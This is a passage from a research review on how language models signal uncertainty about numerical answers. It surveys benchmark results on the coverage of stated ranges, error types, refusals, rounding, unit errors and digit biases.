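This is consistent with a tunnel of β = 0.65, because the middle of the slice would always lie between the 32.5th and 67.5th percentiles of the full distribution, which would keep repeated best guesses close together. It does rule out a very narrow tunnel for these models, since narrow slices would scatter the guesses widely. But a mistaken belief would produce the same pattern without a tunnel.

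Different models also tend to err in the same direction on the same questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič can't say whether this comes from similar training text, the way the questions are built or errors in the answer key. Errors in the key matter for coverage because a sensible range will usually miss a wrong answer. In another of their question sets, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong. If FermiEval's key is about as reliable, even perfectly calibrated 99% ranges might score only about 94%, which is still far above 65%.

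Some evidence supports the tunnel hypothesis. When Epstein and colleagues built ranges directly from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, coverage rose to 85–90%, which fits the idea that the model's distribution is wider than the ranges it states. They also prove a testable consequence of the hypothesis. If someone asks the same question many times at the 90% level, the range from the 5th percentile of the lower bounds to the 95th percentile of the upper bounds should be the correct 90% range, whatever β is. Pooling ranges this way wouldn't help much if the model were stuck on the wrong power of ten. Epstein and colleagues don't report trying this test.

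They do suggest where a tunnel might come from. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has to choose particular assumptions, and its range then reflects only the uncertainty that remains under them. To estimate the weight of all ants, for instance, it might assume that an ant weighs 2 mg and base its range only on uncertainty about the number of ants. Another attempt might assume 5 mg. Each range would leave out the uncertainty about an ant's weight, which shows up only when someone compares the attempts.

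### Forecasts from the news

Forecasting questions depend less on an answer key because later events determine the answers. QuantSightBench (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) uses 1,000 numerical questions from news articles, with answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. All 11 models tested had a documented knowledge cutoff before September 2025. The questions cover quantities such as the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025 (117.6 million ounces) and the number of deaths confirmed by October 2025 in the crash of Air India flight 171 (260). In the main test, models could search a collection of about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% range.

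Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% ranges contained the true answer 79.1% of the time, the best coverage of any model tested. Grok 4 followed at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. Well-calibrated 90% ranges would have missed about 100 of the 1,000 answers, but Gemini's missed 209 and DeepSeek's missed 385. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors, so progress in general ability seems to improve coverage.

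GPT-5.1's ranges contained the true value 74.6% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.4's, but its interval score was clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were wide but contained the true value only 68.0% of the time.

Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. Unlike the models in FermiEval, all three widened their ranges as the requested confidence level rose, but by too little. The gap between the requested level and the actual coverage was largest at 95%.

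The ranges contained the true answer less often when the prompt did not specify a confidence level. GPT-5.4's ranges contained 75.3% of the answers when the prompt specified 90%, but 68.2% when it asked for a range without a level. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 73.6% and 67.0%. The ranges users see in ordinary chats, such as GPT-5.1's "plausible range" for the population of Montreal, usually come without a level, so they may well be narrower than those in the headline results.

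### Large numbers and wide ranges

Models' ranges contained small values more often than large ones. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time. Above 100,000, most did so less than 65% of the time, and several less than half the time. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging scale. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since small values are often counts. A range of 3 to 7 contains half of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, but a forecast of a budget or a population can be off by a factor of ten or more. Models are also more likely to confuse thousands with millions when the values are large.

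Qin and Andriushchenko also tested whether ranges widen when the estimate is poor. They compared the width of each range with the distance from its midpoint to the truth, after dividing both by the true value. For all 11 models, wider ranges went with larger errors. They take this as a sign that the models have some awareness of which questions are hard.

Dividing by the true value weakens this finding, because the division can create the pattern on its own. Suppose a model answers every question with "50 to 150", which has a midpoint of 100. If the true value is 80, the range's width is 1.25 times the truth and the midpoint's error is 0.25 times the truth. If the true value is 20, those ratios rise to 5 and 4, only because the truth is smaller. Real models do adjust their ranges to the question, so some of the trend is probably genuine. A better test would divide by the model's own estimate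 or compare the ranges on a log scale.

### Why more searching goes with lower coverage

In the main test, each model decided for itself when to stop searching. Coverage was about 86% for forecasts after one round of searching and fell steadily to 65% after five rounds. Because the models chose when to stop, this drop does not by itself show that the articles misled them.

Coverage may also fall because the model searches more on harder questions. If the first search turns up an official estimate that is nearly final, the model can stop and give a narrow range that is probably right. If the articles disagree about a death toll, it will tend to search again. The forecasts with five rounds would then be mostly about hard questions, and their coverage might have been just as low, or lower, after one round. Qin and Andriushchenko favor this explanation but didn't test it. One could test it by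 assigning the number of rounds at random and checking whether coverage still falls.

Searching may itself also make answers less accurate. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked four models the same questions about population statistics with and without web search, so the questions were equally hard in both conditions. Search increased the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. The error of GPT-5.2 fell by about half, but on only 32 questions, so this could be chance. The experiment used only 25 questions from each of four datasets, and it measured the error of the best guess, not coverage. In QuantSightBench, models generally did better with the search tool than without it, and the weaker models gained the most. Question difficulty therefore seems the likelier reason for most of the drop, but nobody has measured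 its share.

### More reasoning, mixed results

Many current models let the user choose how long they reason before answering. Qin and Andriushchenko varied this setting for four models, giving them a short background text but no search tool, and measured the coverage of their 90% ranges:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
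| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Only Opus clearly improved. Its coverage rose by seven points and its interval score also got better, so it did more than widen its ranges. With about 1,000 questions, the differences of 2 or 3 points for the other models may be due to chance.

Hobor and colleagues varied reasoning effort for nine models and found no consistent benefit. Overall, more effort widened the ranges without significantly changing coverage. The widening is the opposite of what one might expect if written reasoning narrows a model's view, as Epstein and colleagues suggest. The comparison isn't clean, because some models answered different sets of questions at different settings. Gemini 3 Pro gave no valid answer to 21.5% of the questions at low effort but gave valid answers to all of them at high effort, and those it answered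 at low effort tended to be easier.

### Population statistics

Hobor and colleagues found far lower coverage than the other tests did. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs, each with a 95% range. Between 9% and 44% of the ranges contained the true value, depending on the model and the reasoning effort. Larger models did much better than smaller ones in the same family. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

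The questions were hard because Hobor and colleagues calculated the statistics from raw data and chose ones that don't appear ready-made in published sources. Some of the overconfidence in this test may also come from the wording, which could have led models to misunderstand what the range should express. One question was what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness, with a "95% confidence interval" for the answer. In a survey report, that phrase usually refers to sampling error, the amount by which a result might differ if the researchers had interviewed other people. For a survey of 500 people with a result of 10%, it is about 2.6 points either way. A model that interprets the phrase this way could answer "10%, from 7.4% to 12.6%" even if its own guess could easily be off by ten points.

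In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 and 2025, such as o4-mini, for a full probability distribution for each of 178 statistics. They told the models more explicitly to express doubt about the value for the whole population, not the variation between individuals. For statistics about company finances, even the best models' ranges had to extend about three of their stated standard deviations from the center to include 80% of the true values. In a bell curve, 1.28 standard deviations cover 80% of the probability, so the models were severely overconfident. They were also overconfident about health statistics, but less so.

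The models were underconfident about job-market statistics, such as average salaries. This is one of the few exceptions to the general pattern, along with LifeEval's mild underconfidence at a margin of 20 years. The models' estimates were inaccurate, and five job listings drawn at random gave a better estimate of the average, but the models stated even more doubt than their errors called for. This exception rests on only 43 statistics.

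Renda and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers were more accurate when their stated uncertainty was lower. This held for the health statistics but not reliably for company finances or the job market. Changing the temperature, reasoning effort or way of asking made little difference.

### Newer models with data and code

The models in all these tests date from before mid-2026. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on a different kind of task. A model receives an artificial dataset with a story about what the data describe, and has to estimate how much one thing changes another, such as how much irrigation affects soil erosion. It can write and run code, and many tasks ask for a 95% range. Leban and colleagues know the right answers because they generated the data.

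The true effect fell inside 39% of the 2,231 ranges the models stated. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 46%. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had the highest rate, and GPT-5.5 and the small Gemma 4 26B had the lowest. So new models with statistical software can still be badly overconfident.

With clean measurements, 79% of the ranges contained the truth. Only 29% did in the hardest version, where the dataset had noisy stand-ins in place of important variables. The models nearly always calculated their ranges with standard methods, which typically capture how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next. These methods don't automatically account for a variable that the model has reconstructed badly from poor measurements, so in such cases they tend to give a narrow range around the wrong estimate.

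Leban and colleagues attribute 72% of the misses to ranges that were in the right place but too narrow. Half of these ranges would have needed to be at least 2.7 times as wide to contain the truth. However, their definition of the right place is generous for small effects, because they divide the error by one plus a measure of the effect's scale. In one task the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017 with a range of −0.048 to 0.013. Dividing reduces the error from 0.104 to about 0.09, which is under the limit of 0.25, so the range counts as in the right place but too narrow. But the estimate is a seventh of the true effect, and the range misses the truth by more than its own width.

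The test also has limited bearing on doses and distances that a model recalls from memory. For these, the model has no dataset or formula for calculating the width of a range, so it has to estimate how reliable its recall is. Newer models could be better or worse at that than at statistics.

### Do people give better ranges?

People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. It is hard to compare them directly with models because much of the research that includes both uses yes-or-no questions. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people recruited online answered such questions and stated how likely they were to be right. They got 66% right and gave an average confidence of 70%, so they were only slightly overconfident. Every language model in the study was more confident than they were. The people also expressed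 doubt much more often than the models, putting their chance of being right at 50:50 in nearly 35% of their answers.

The same people might not do well on FermiEval. Someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question can say "50%" and be perfectly calibrated. But to give a 90% range for the weight of all ants, that person has to judge how far off their own wild guess could be, which is much harder. Epstein and colleagues tested only models, as did Qin and Andriushchenko, so a fair comparison would require asking people the same questions.

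## Whether models signal doubt about numbers as well as about other facts

The few comparisons that exist suggest that how well models signal doubt depends more on a question's difficulty than on whether its answer is a number, though all of them have confounding factors. The narrow ranges in FermiEval and QuantSightBench can't show whether models do worse on numbers than on other facts, because both benchmarks asked only for numbers. The same models might be just as overconfident about names and places.

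A fair test would ask the same models numerical and non-numerical questions of equal difficulty. A model that gets 95% of capital cities right but only 40% of river lengths will probably look more overconfident about rivers, but it might look just as overconfident about the names of mayors if it knew only 40% of those. The test also needs a defensible tolerance for numerical answers, since requiring the exact kilometer would make river lengths almost impossible to get right. Finally, it should separate facts that the model failed to learn from outcomes that nobody can know. A better model would get a river's length right, because the length is in an atlas. For the age at which a particular person will die, the best possible answer is a guess with a well-calibrated probability.

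### Ages at death and trivia

Michael and colleagues came closest to such a test. They gave the same 11 models, from 2024 and 2025, both factual questions and LifeEval, their test of guessing ages at death to within a set margin. The factual questions came from BoolQ, a set of true-or-false trivia, and SciQ, a set of science questions with four options each. Averaging the results of the individual models gives these figures:

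| Questions | Models | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Reasoning | 84.6% | 93.0% | 0.10 |
| BoolQ | Chat | 79.8% | 92.0% | 0.12 |
| SciQ | Reasoning | 97.5% | 91.1% | 0.06 |
| SciQ | Chat | 95.2% | 90.9% | 0.07 |
| LifeEval | Reasoning | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 |
| LifeEval | Chat | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 |

The chat models are calibrated worst on LifeEval, and almost as badly on BoolQ, but the reasoning models are calibrated best on LifeEval. If numbers were a special problem, both groups should do worst there.

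The reasoning models and the other models guessed ages about equally well. Even the best possible guess on every question would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average, and both groups came within about 4 points of that. Almost all of the difference between them was in their confidence, which correlated with the real chance of success at 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

Some of the reasoning models probably used memorized values from the life tables that supply the true probabilities. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for specific values from these tables. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from o3, but in almost none from GPT-4o or the Claude models. A model that has memorized the tables can calculate its chance of success instead of judging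 it. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037 on the 692 questions where the check found no trace of the tables, so memorization doesn't explain the whole advantage.

LifeEval is also a poor proxy for questions about doses. Average lifespans are common knowledge, and nearly all the uncertainty is about how long a particular person will live. The correct dose is already settled, and the uncertainty is about whether the model learned it. A model could estimate the first kind of uncertainty well and the second badly.

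### The hard-easy effect

Question difficulty explains much of the pattern. Confidence tends to exceed accuracy on hard tests and fall short of it on easy ones. Psychologists described this hard-easy effect in people in the 1970s, and Michael and colleagues found it in language models.

The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy when questions get harder or easier. In LifeEval, widening the margin from 1 year to 20 raised the actual chance of success by 82 points (from 9.6% to 92.0%) but average confidence by only 46 (from 34.2% to 80.5%), even though the models were giving the same kind of number both times.

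To compare models, Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and 1 means it doesn't adjust at all. The average was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996, so its confidence stayed near 80% on average whether its answer had to be within 1 year or 20 years of the correct one.

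Hard questions cause the same trouble when the answers aren't numbers. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4o got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%. That is 50 points of overconfidence, compared with 5 points on LifeEval. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the puzzles were easy, and it got 97% right with 98% confidence. (Only 86 puzzles were left after the researchers removed those that some model had failed to answer in a usable form.)

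Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. If confidence follows a straight line between the LifeEval figures for margins of 1 year and 20 years, the models would be roughly 75% confident where they have an 82% chance of being right. On BoolQ, the 11 models were right 82% of the time and had an average confidence of 92%. At about the same difficulty, they were overconfident about trivia and slightly underconfident about ages, which is the opposite of what one would expect if numbers were the problem. The comparison is crude, partly because LifeEval questions state the margin, which indicates how hard each one is. Questions about trivia or doses contain no such clue.

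### Error rates by type of answer

Other studies have compared types of answer without asking models for their confidence. The oldest, *DefAn* (Rahman, Usman and colleagues, 2024), tested six models that are now long out of date, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on more than 75,000 prompts. All six had an error rate of 100% on Australian census figures, such as the number of children under five in New South Wales in 2001. On the public part of the test, they got 88% to 97% of university rankings wrong, but only 15% to 50% of questions about soccer World Cup finals, which mostly ask for teams and places.

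This comparison is unfair because far more web pages name World Cup winners than list census counts by age group. Rahman and colleagues also marked answers only right or wrong, so a population figure that was off by 1% presumably got no credit. They report error rates of 98% to 100% for math questions, some as simple as 1 + 1, which suggests that the grading was faulty as well as the models.

Rahman and colleagues asked each census question in 15 different wordings and measured how often the answers agreed. Every model scored 7%, or about 1 in 15, which is what a model would get by giving a different number each time. The models had no stable answer, but someone who asked only once couldn't have noticed.

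Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, found something close to the reverse. They drew 2,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, with equal numbers of four types, and asked GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B about them without providing any documents. The results for GPT-4o in English were:

| Type of fact | Wrong | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% | 63.4% | 2.4% |
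| Relations between people or organizations | 31.7% | 65.8% | 2.5% |
| Quantities | 16.5% | 80.9% | 2.6% |
| Places | 12.8% | 84.8% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o got quantities wrong about half as often as dates. There were probably about 165 questions of each type, so the gap between quantities and places could be due to chance, but the gap between quantities and dates is too large to be. Dates contain digits too, so grouping them with quantities as "numbers" would hide this difference. Many of the date errors seem to be mix-ups, because substituted dates, such as a death date in place of a birth date, made up 28% of all wrong answers.

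In two smaller breakdowns, the error rate for numbers was somewhat higher than average. *HalluEntity* (2025) found errors in 36.2% of numbers and 30.9% of proper nouns in biographies written by ChatGPT, a small difference. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 400 real conversations with 25 models. The error rate was 60% both for math and number problems and for questions about dates and times, compared with 31.4% overall. But these topics include calculations as well as recalled facts.

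Accuracy also depends on the kind of number. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked for values that Norwegian law fixes at a stated date, such as tax rates, benefit amounts and age limits, and accepted only the exact value. Claude Opus 5.5 got 70.8% of the percentages right but only 32.9% of the amounts in kroner, probably because a percentage has fewer plausible values than an amount. The gap might be much smaller if answers within a few percent were accepted.

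None of these studies recorded how confident the models were in each type of answer. No study seems to have done this for short factual questions like those in SimpleQA Verified. Such a study would give the most direct comparison of numbers with names, dates and places.

### When models decline to give a number

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. In Shen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o declined 2.4% of the questions about dates and 2.6% of those about quantities, although it got dates wrong twice as often as quantities. Its refusal rate was similarly low for all four types of question, so users could not tell from its refusals which types of answer to distrust.

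Nicolaysen's results suggest that some models can do better than this, but that newer ones don't always. Some of the legal values took effect after the models' training data ended, so that data shouldn't have included them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave no usable answer for 30 of 36 such values, compared with 39 of 531 earlier ones. These counts include formatting faults as well as refusals, but a formatting fault should be about as likely for a new law as for an old one. Opus 4.5 therefore probably detected that most of the later values were outside its training data.

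Its successor, Opus 4.6, left only 1 of the 36 unanswered. Across the whole test it was right about as often as Opus 4.5 (43.9% against 45.1%), but it gave more wrong answers, not counting outdated ones (44.4% against 37.3%). Opus 5.5 also answered nearly everything, failing to give a usable answer only 0.5% of the time. It was right 46.7% of the time, gave an outdated value 6.5% of the time and was otherwise wrong 46.4% of the time. Every prompt required a bare number at the end, which may have discouraged refusals, and Nicolaysen didn't score any hedging that came before the number.

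### Facts that appear only once

Legal amounts are rare facts, and there is a mathematical reason to expect models to make errors on rare facts. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose that a fifth of the arbitrary facts in the training text appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, implies that about a fifth of the arbitrary facts in further text of the same kind will be new. A model that imitates the text well must therefore produce claims that are not in its training text about a fifth of the time. Nothing in its training text distinguishes the true claims from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of the new claims it produces will be false.

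Under some assumptions about how the facts are distributed, the formula holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

In this formula, n is the number of training documents, and "miscalibration" is how far the frequency of the model's statements differs from their frequency in real text. It does not involve stated confidence.

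Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their example is birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had no further training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (The 2024 formula would guarantee nothing here. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and 300/364 is already 0.82. One of the bounds in the 2025 paper uses the same ratio without the factor of 300.)

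The argument does predict errors on exact numbers that appear in few places. A census count for one age group, for example, follows no simple rule and has thousands of plausible wrong values. But the title of an obscure dissertation is just as hard, so the difficulty comes from rarity, not from the answer being a number. The floor doesn't apply to a common dose, which appears often in the training data, or to anything that follows from a rule, such as a sum.

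Counting answers within a tolerance as correct weakens the prediction further. Suppose a town could have anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 people, with all sizes equally likely on a log scale. A blind guess has almost no chance of being exactly right but about a 1 in 23 chance of being within 10%. If a model has learned that the town has a hospital and two high schools, it can do much better, and the population is no longer an arbitrary fact in Kalai and Vempala's sense.

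The floor on errors doesn't stop a model from signalling doubt, which matters more for calibration. A model could get every rare number wrong and still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense if it stated a confidence near zero each time. Kalai and colleagues argue that models don't do this because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They point out that such guesses are often specific, like "September 30", when "Sometime in autumn" would be safer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who was born in autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

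### "About", round figures and extra digits

A vaguer answer is more likely to be true. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) measured this for short factual answers in general. Accuracy rose step by step as the answers became less specific, though the models didn't trade specificity for accuracy on their own. A model can easily make a number vaguer by rounding it or writing "about".

People often signal doubt about a number by rounding it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), which reviews research on how people express doubt, notes that a figure like 65% often stands for an approximation because people treat multiples of 5 as round. Similarly, "2,300 km" suggests an estimate, while "2,283 km" suggests a measurement. Writing 2,283 without knowing the distance that well is false precision, which readers can't easily spot.

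Nobody seems to have tested directly whether language models follow this convention, with answers that are less accurate when they contain "about" or a round figure and more accurate when they have more digits. There are some reasons to doubt that they do.

Models may round numbers out of habit. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that 89% to 97% of the portfolio allocations recommended by models in the GPT-5.4 family were multiples of 5, although the prompt hadn't asked for round figures. Web search reduced this to between 63% and 69%. The models may have rounded less because they had better information, or because they copied unrounded figures from web pages.

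In other tasks, models avoid round numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) studied how models choose a number between 1 and 30. Before chat training, they picked multiples of 10 slightly more often than chance would predict, but afterward they picked them at about 6% of the chance rate. Doubt about the facts can't explain this avoidance, since no choice in the task is right or wrong.

Even the confidence figures that models state are mostly round, in newer models as well as the older ones that Michael and colleagues tested. On a general knowledge exam in *Rescaling confidence* (2026), three values made up 83.2% of the confidence figures from GPT-5.2 and 91.5% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave 100 most often. In two open-weight models, rounding was closely tied to the token probabilities of round numbers. The paper attributes the rounding to how often such numbers occur in training text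 rather than to real self-assessment.

Hedging words may be even less reliable than confidence figures. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models an answer to an exam question and asked how likely it was to be correct. They presented the answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by an average of 18 points when they replied with a percentage and 27 points when they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The study used multiple-choice questions and didn't separate out the numerical ones, so these results may not apply to hedged quantities such as "about 2,300 km".

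*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes giving words such as "about" and "approximately" a fixed meaning. A program compares each number with a trusted value and can allow a set margin of error if the model uses one of these words. This would stop a model from using them to excuse an error of any size, but it doesn't show whether models use them when they should.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Each rounded answer implies a range, such as 2,250 to 2,350 for "2,300", and a grader could check how often the true value falls inside it, as with stated ranges. Some round answers will be exact rather than rounded, but only about one distance in a hundred ends in two zeros by chance. The grader could also compare the errors of answers with and without "about" on questions of similar difficulty.

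Ordinary grading doesn't check whether a number's precision is justified. The grading instructions that Haas and colleagues use for SimpleQA Verified include an example where the correct answer is "120k" and anything from 118,000 to 122,000 is acceptable. Both "120k" and "120,314" count as correct, even though nothing in the reference answer supports the last three digits of 120,314.

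## The size, direction and digits of wrong numbers

There are three common ways to measure how far off a number is. The absolute error is the gap between the answer and the truth, in the units of the question. The relative error, familiar from tolerances, divides that gap by the truth. The logarithmic error is

log₁₀(answer / truth),

which is 0 for a perfect answer, 1 for an answer ten times too large and −1 for an answer ten times too small. (Physicists call one unit on this scale a dex. Natural logs work equally well, but base 10 makes factors of ten easy to see.)

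Suppose a model answers these seven invented questions:

| Quantity | Truth | Answer | Absolute error | Relative error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a bridge | 2,000 m | 2,040 m | 40 m | 2% | 0.009 |
| Weight of a parcel | 5 kg | 4.9 kg | 0.1 kg | 2% | −0.009 |
| Population of a town | 40,000 | 41,200 | 1,200 | 3% | 0.013 |
| Height of a tower | 300 m | 288 m | 12 m | 4% | −0.018 |
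| Length of a road | 80 km | 8 km | 72 km | 90% | −1 |
| Volume of a tank | 50 L | 500 L | 450 L | 900% | 1 |
| Width of a cable | 12 mm | 12,000 mm | 11,988 mm | 99,900% | 3 |

The median relative error is 4%, even though three of the seven answers are off by a factor of ten or more. It would still be 4% if those three were off by a factor of a million. The mean is too sensitive to extreme errors. It is about 14,400%, and the cable answer alone accounts for nearly all of that.

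Relative error also makes the road look much better than the tank, although both answers are off by a factor of ten. Log errors are the same size for both, but the signed errors cancel when averaged. It is more useful to report the share of answers that are off by more than a factor of two, ten or a thousand, separately for answers that are too high and too low.

### Patterns in wrong answers

The size of an error often hints at its cause. If the right answer is 2,280 km, five common kinds of error might look like this:

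| Kind of error | Answer | Answer divided by truth |
|---|---|---|
| Small arithmetic slip | 2,268 km | 0.995 |
| One wrong digit | 2,580 km | 1.13 |
| Misplaced decimal point | 22,800 km | exactly 10 |
| Swapped unit | 1,417 km | 0.62, the number of miles in a kilometer |
| True number for something else | 2,690 km, the distance by road | no fixed value |

The size of the error from one wrong digit depends on the digit's place. A wrong last digit hardly matters, but writing 9,280 km instead of 2,280 km makes the distance about four times too long. The error is always less than a factor of ten because the number of digits stays the same. A misplaced decimal point keeps every digit and changes the size by exactly a power of ten. Swapping metric units, such as grams for milligrams, does the same, so a reader can't tell these two mistakes apart by the size of the error. Other unit swaps are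 easier to recognize by their ratios, such as 1.61 for miles and kilometers or 2.2 for pounds and kilograms.

A plausibility check compares the answer with a range of reasonable values. Here it would catch only the 22,800 km, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth. The distance by road is the hardest error to catch because it is the correct answer to a different question, so catching it requires looking up the fact. GPT-4o made the same kind of error in Shen and colleagues' test when it gave death dates as birth dates.

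The pattern is only a clue to the cause, because a model that misreads a question and then calculates correctly can produce almost any number. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also grades wrong answers by type, separating arithmetic and copying errors from errors of logic.

### How far off wrong answers are

Few studies publish the full distribution of their errors. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) gives a fairly detailed one for school word problems. After ordinary training, the model's wrong answers were seldom close. It got 726 answers exactly right and had 32 near misses, but made 331 errors that the paper classes as catastrophic. It made 16 errors of scale, and 9 answers were off by a factor of ten. These problems require calculation, where one wrong step can throw the answer off by any amount, so errors in numbers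 that a model recalls from memory may follow a different pattern.

The paper's histogram shows the logarithm of the absolute error. An answer of 1,168 instead of 1,000, which is 17% too high, therefore counts the same as an answer of 169 instead of 1, which is 169 times the correct value, because both are off by 168.

More accurate models don't necessarily make milder errors. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) used ratings of how serious each error was, and found 85 pairs of open models with matched accuracy but clearly different distributions of severity. Larger models made fewer errors, but a greater share of their errors were very serious. The ratings cover errors of all kinds, so they don't show how far off the wrong numbers were.

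### Factors of ten and swapped units

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, studied unit errors by taking word problems with exact answers and restating their quantities in smaller units, so that 2 m became 200 cm, while still asking for the answer in the original unit. On 1,000 such pairs, Mistral Small 4 got 98.0% right in the original wording and 69.9% after the change. Of its 301 wrong answers after the change, 265 were off by exactly a power of ten: 96 by 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. One question asked for the total length in meters of 11 boards, each 330 centimeters long. The model multiplied correctly but answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3.

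The other four systems, all open models with at most 20 billion parameters, got at least 97.1% of the restated questions right. Nearly all of Mistral's power-of-ten errors came from two of the four types of question.

Software that checks only the format would accept "3630 meters", a number followed by a valid unit. A check on size would catch the error, since 11 boards don't stretch for 3.6 km. Models often miss such errors. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), models often rechecked their work when an arithmetic mistake was planted in the written reasoning, but they tended to accept unit mistakes without comment. The unit mistakes cut accuracy by about 9% on average, though some questions didn't specify the answer's unit.

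Translation also causes errors in scale. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands and hundred millions, so a translator from English has to regroup the digits. In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), models translated numbers with large units correctly 82% of the time into Chinese and 78% into English. The best model averaged more than 96% accuracy across all types of number.

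Conversion errors can be far larger in science. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads curves from physics papers and software converts the values. One paper plotted the square of a quantity. Sometimes both the model and the software took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either mistake made a correct reading wrong by about 8 dex, a factor of 100 million.

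The developers now have the model report the plotted values unchanged and name the quantity, and the software converts them once. This reduced the error for that paper to 0.04 dex, or about 10%. The software also checks whether the size of the values is plausible for the named quantity, in case the model has already converted them. In one case this check prevented an error of 6 dex. But it can't correct values the model misread, and one of the three papers that triggered it still had an error of 3.4 dex.

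### Benford's law and the digit 1

Some errors may come from a preference for certain digits. In many collections of real numbers, such as populations and financial accounts, the first digit is 1 far more often than 9. This regularity is called Benford's law, and it gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Benford's law predicts that 1 will be the first digit of 30.1% of numbers and 9 the first digit of 4.6%. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) investigated whether language models learn this imbalance from their training text and then write too many small digits.

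Researchers first counted digits in the 22.4 terabytes of public text assembled to train OLMo 2, an open model. The counts closely matched Benford's law, under which numbers begin with small digits more often than large ones. The researchers then built a test whose correct answers contain each digit from 0 to 9 equally often. It has seven tasks with over 1,000 questions each: adding or subtracting, multiplying, dividing, evaluating a function, finding a root to the nearest whole number, solving a linear equation and continuing a sequence.

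The six open models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, all wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were scarce. The skew was even stronger in the first digit where a wrong answer differed from the right one, and these digits closely followed Benford's law.

That last result may instead arise because multiplication and division tend to produce numbers that start with small digits. A model that misreads an equation and solves the misread version correctly will therefore often give an answer that starts with 1, even if it has no bias toward that digit.

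A simpler experiment is harder to explain this way. Shao and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to double the last number in a list, which requires identifying that number first. The model identified last numbers beginning with 1 or 2 much more reliably than those beginning with 8 or 9. When a list ended in 1.81 and 8.26, it gave 1.81 as the last number.

### Where the preference arises

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the values in a list of numbers. After the last layer, an output matrix turns this list into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix after an earlier layer to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there.

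Shao and colleagues used the logit lens on cases where the model was unsure of the next digit. Larger digits gained strength early and gradually, while 1 gained most of its strength in the last few layers. When they started from layers where 1, 3 and 6 were equally probable, the probability of 1 rose fastest.

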